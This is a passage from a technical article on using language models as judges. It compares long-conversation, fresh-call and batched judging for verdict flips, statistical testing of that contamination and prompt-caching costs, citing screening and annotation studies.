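The second fresh run is essential. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 records twice under nominally identical conditions. Both runs found 82% to 83% of the studies known to be eligible, yet they disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%. If the team had added a history before the second run, it might have blamed the history for all 94. (GPT-5.4 read these records in batches, so the noise for single items could be different.)

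With 1,000 items, a flip rate of 5% has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The excess is less certain, because it is a difference between two such rates. Suppose 80 verdicts flip with the real history and 50 flip in the second fresh run, and 25 items are in both groups. Then 55 items flip only with the history and 25 only in the second fresh run:

excess = (55 − 25) / 1,000 = 3.0 points

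standard error = √((0.055 + 0.025 − 0.03²) / 1,000) = 0.9 points

The 95% margin is about 1.7 points, so an excess of 3 points is unlikely to be chance. The team would need about 4,700 items to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 1 point. If many items share a logged history, the true margin is wider, and the team should estimate it by resampling whole conversations.

The team uses the filler run to estimate how much of the excess comes simply from having a long conversation. To isolate the effect of the verdicts, the team compares the real history with the one in which the verdicts are reversed, since both contain the same earlier items. If the log also contains reasons, they would contradict the reversed verdicts, so the team should delete the reasons and any hidden reasoning from both versions and rerun the real history without them.

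Reversing every verdict also creates a history in which the judge seems to have approved terrible code. Xie and Alanwar found that models became less certain when the earlier verdicts didn't fit the texts. Shuffling the earlier verdicts is milder. In their tests, it changed 5% to 19% of decisions, while lowering every earlier verdict by one level changed 8% to 54%.

The team should count flips even if it has correct answers, because an overall score can hide them. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared single calls with shuffled batches of 20 in five literature reviews. Llama 3.3 70B changed 5.6% to 26.7% of its decisions, depending on the review, and GPT-5-mini changed 1.3% to 14.0%. In one review, batching raised Llama's score from 0.37 to 0.46 on a measure that gives extra weight to finding relevant studies,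 even though 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. Hida and colleagues didn't repeat the single calls, so some of these changes may be noise.

### Does one long conversation save tokens?

Temkit writes that fresh contexts cost more because they can't use prompt caching. Caching lets a provider reuse its processing of the start of a prompt and charge less for it.

Suppose the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, and the judge assesses 50 items of 500 tokens with replies of 100. In one conversation, each request repeats everything before it:

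50 × 2,000 + 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) + 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 860,000 input tokens

Fifty fresh calls of 2,500 input tokens each send 125,000 tokens in total. Caching doesn't change which protocol costs more, because fresh calls can share the cached instructions. The table uses the prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* as of early December 2026. A million input tokens cost $2.00 normally, $2.50 when the provider writes them to the cache and $0.10 when it reads them back.

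| Arrangement | New tokens | Cached tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 31,900 | 828,100 | $1.72 | $0.163 |
| Fresh calls | 27,000 | 98,000 | $0.25 | $0.065 |
| All 50 items in one prompt | 27,000 | 0 | $0.054 | $0.054 |

The replies add five cents in each case. The conversation is therefore the most expensive option with or without caching. Listing all the items in one prompt is the only option cheaper than fresh calls, and with caching it saves about one cent per 50 items, or roughly $2 per 10,000.

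The gap between the conversation and fresh calls widens if the judge reasons before answering. When a Claude model keeps its earlier reasoning, Anthropic counts that reasoning as input, even when it comes from the cache. Reasoning of 1,000 tokens per verdict would add 1,225,000 input tokens to the conversation and none to the fresh calls.

A misplaced cache marker can easily reverse this result. Anthropic's automatic caching marks the end of the last block, which in a fresh call is the item. Because the item changes every time, the developer pays to write the whole prompt to the cache on each call and never reads anything back. The fresh calls would then cost 31 cents, about twice as much as the conversation. To avoid this, the developer has to place the marker at the end of the instructions.

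A developer who sends all 50 calls at once would pay for 50 cache writes, because the cached text becomes available only once the first response begins. The developer can avoid this by sending one call, waiting for its reply to start and then sending the other 49 in parallel, which isn't possible within one conversation. Alternatively, Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends filling the cache beforehand with a request that generates no output.

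OpenAI's terms are similar. For GPT-5.6 and later models, storing input in the cache for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 or 0.05 times that price. By default, the developer also pays to cache each item, but can avoid that charge by marking only the instructions for caching.

A conversation can be cheaper than fresh calls when the instructions are just too short to cache. OpenAI's minimum for these models is 1,024 tokens. With instructions of 1,000 tokens, 50 comments of 20 tokens and replies of 5, the fresh calls would cost the same as 51,000 input tokens at the normal rate. The conversation soon passes the minimum, so at the 0.05 rate it would cost about 7,700. Adding 24 useful tokens to the instructions would cut the cost of the fresh calls to about 4,800. OpenAI suggests lengthening short instructions this way when many calls will reuse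 them.

Independent calls can also use batch processing, in which the provider returns the results later. Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists batched input, output and cached tokens at half price. The turns of a conversation can't be submitted together, because each turn needs the previous reply.

The audit is also affordable. With histories like the one in this example, five runs of 1,000 items would use about 57 million input tokens and cost roughly $120 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, without caching or batch discounts.

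### Reasons to keep some context

The case for putting many items in one prompt is stronger than the case for using a growing conversation. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. Six models lost less than 2 points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt, and batching cut costs by more than 80%. Most of the saving comes from sending the instructions once per batch, so caching them would now provide much of it. Xie and Alanwar calculate that separate calls with cached instructions cost less than uncached batches of k items when cached input is priced below 1/k of the normal input rate, ignoring the initial cache write. Claude Fable 5.2 prices cached input at 0.025 of the normal rate, which makes separate calls cheaper than batches of up to 39 items.

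Seeing other items may also help a judge use the scale consistently. Several of the models that Pipal and colleagues tested sorted tweets by topic more accurately as the batches grew, perhaps because the other tweets made the boundaries between topics clearer. Xie and Alanwar found a similar benefit in four larger models that rated how harmful comments were. These models gave many comments the same rating when judging them one at a time. In batches, they ranked harmful comments above harmless ones more reliably, by 0.011 to 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, putting the same comments in new random batches changed 8% to 15% of the decisions.

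A judge that adjusts to its batch can also behave as if there were a quota. When Llama screened studies in batches instead of single calls, it included more of them in the four reviews where at most 20% were relevant, but its inclusion rate fell by 25 percentage points in the review where 53% were relevant. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend towards including a moderate share of every batch, though only one review had a high share of relevant studies.

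Worked examples can provide a common scale without this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch showed Gemini 3 Flash five graded answers from a chemistry exam, balanced between passes and fails, before each new answer. Its accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, as 54 verdicts became correct and 32 became incorrect. Many of the verdicts concerned the same students' answers, so they are weaker evidence of a gain than 819 independent verdicts would be.

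These examples differ from a chat history because people had checked the grades, and the researchers had chosen the examples in advance and controlled their mix. In a chat, the judge grades the eleventh student after seeing its own ten unchecked verdicts on earlier students. Fixed examples can still make a judge too strict or too lenient, but the judge grades every student under the same conditions. The examples are part of the instructions, so the developer can cache them and test a different set.

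The evidence that Kapetanovic and colleagues cite on calibration among human raters also supports giving a judge fixed examples more than it supports leaving in whatever history the conversation has accumulated. A developer can get the benefit of calibration by showing every judge the same scored examples, without showing it the item's last score.

Some items are conversations, such as customer-support chats. The judge needs to read the whole chat to rate it, so the earlier turns aren't contamination. The developer can paste the transcript into a single user message, with the speakers labelled and the judge's earlier ratings left out. To rate each reply separately, the developer makes a new call for each one, containing the transcript up to that point. The case for this layout is based on the self-attribution results of Khullar and colleagues, not on a direct test with support chats.

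### When items have to share a prompt

If a team has to batch its items because of a request limit or because it works in a chat window, listing them in one prompt is cheaper than adding them one by one to a conversation. The next most useful step is to judge a sample of the items in fresh contexts and count how many judgments differ, as Hida and colleagues advise.

Shuffling the order adds no tokens, but it only spreads the neighbours' influence more evenly. Voting over a few shuffled orders removes too few of the flips between batches to justify the extra tokens. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, 71% to 76% of those flips remained with three orders, and 60% to 69% remained with five. In the cost example, five orders would use 135,000 input tokens, more than the 125,000 for fresh calls. Interleaving items that deserve a "yes" with items that deserve a "no" has even less support, since Temkit's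 own results don't show that it helps.

Temkit also suggests reserving fresh calls for items the judge is unsure about. Histories shifted those verdicts more, but judges are sure about most items, and many of their verdicts on those items flip too. For example, if a judge is unsure about 20% of items and flips 25% of those verdicts and 12% of the rest, unsure items account for 5 of the 14.6 flips per 100 items. Judging them again in fresh contexts would leave about two thirds of the flips. A team that has to batch its items may also have trouble identifying the unsure ones. Both Temkit and Xie and Alanwar measured uncertainty in fresh contexts, but the team would have to rely on the judge's uncertainty within the batch, which the other items may already have affected.

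Another option is to move the pass mark until batches pass as many items as fresh calls do. This corrects a judge that has become too strict or too lenient overall, but in Xie and Alanwar's tests it fixed less than a fifth of the disagreement between majority verdicts from fifteen batches and fresh verdicts. Temkit recommends monitoring the share of approvals, but this has a similar weakness because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

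A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can do better by changing the model's attention mask, which controls what tokens the model can use. The team can set the mask so that the model processes each item and its verdict using only the instructions and that item. Each verdict is then independent of the other items by design, provided that the item's label and position number don't depend on its place in the list. Xie and Alanwar recommend this as an alternative to separate calls, though they did not test it on their judging tasks.
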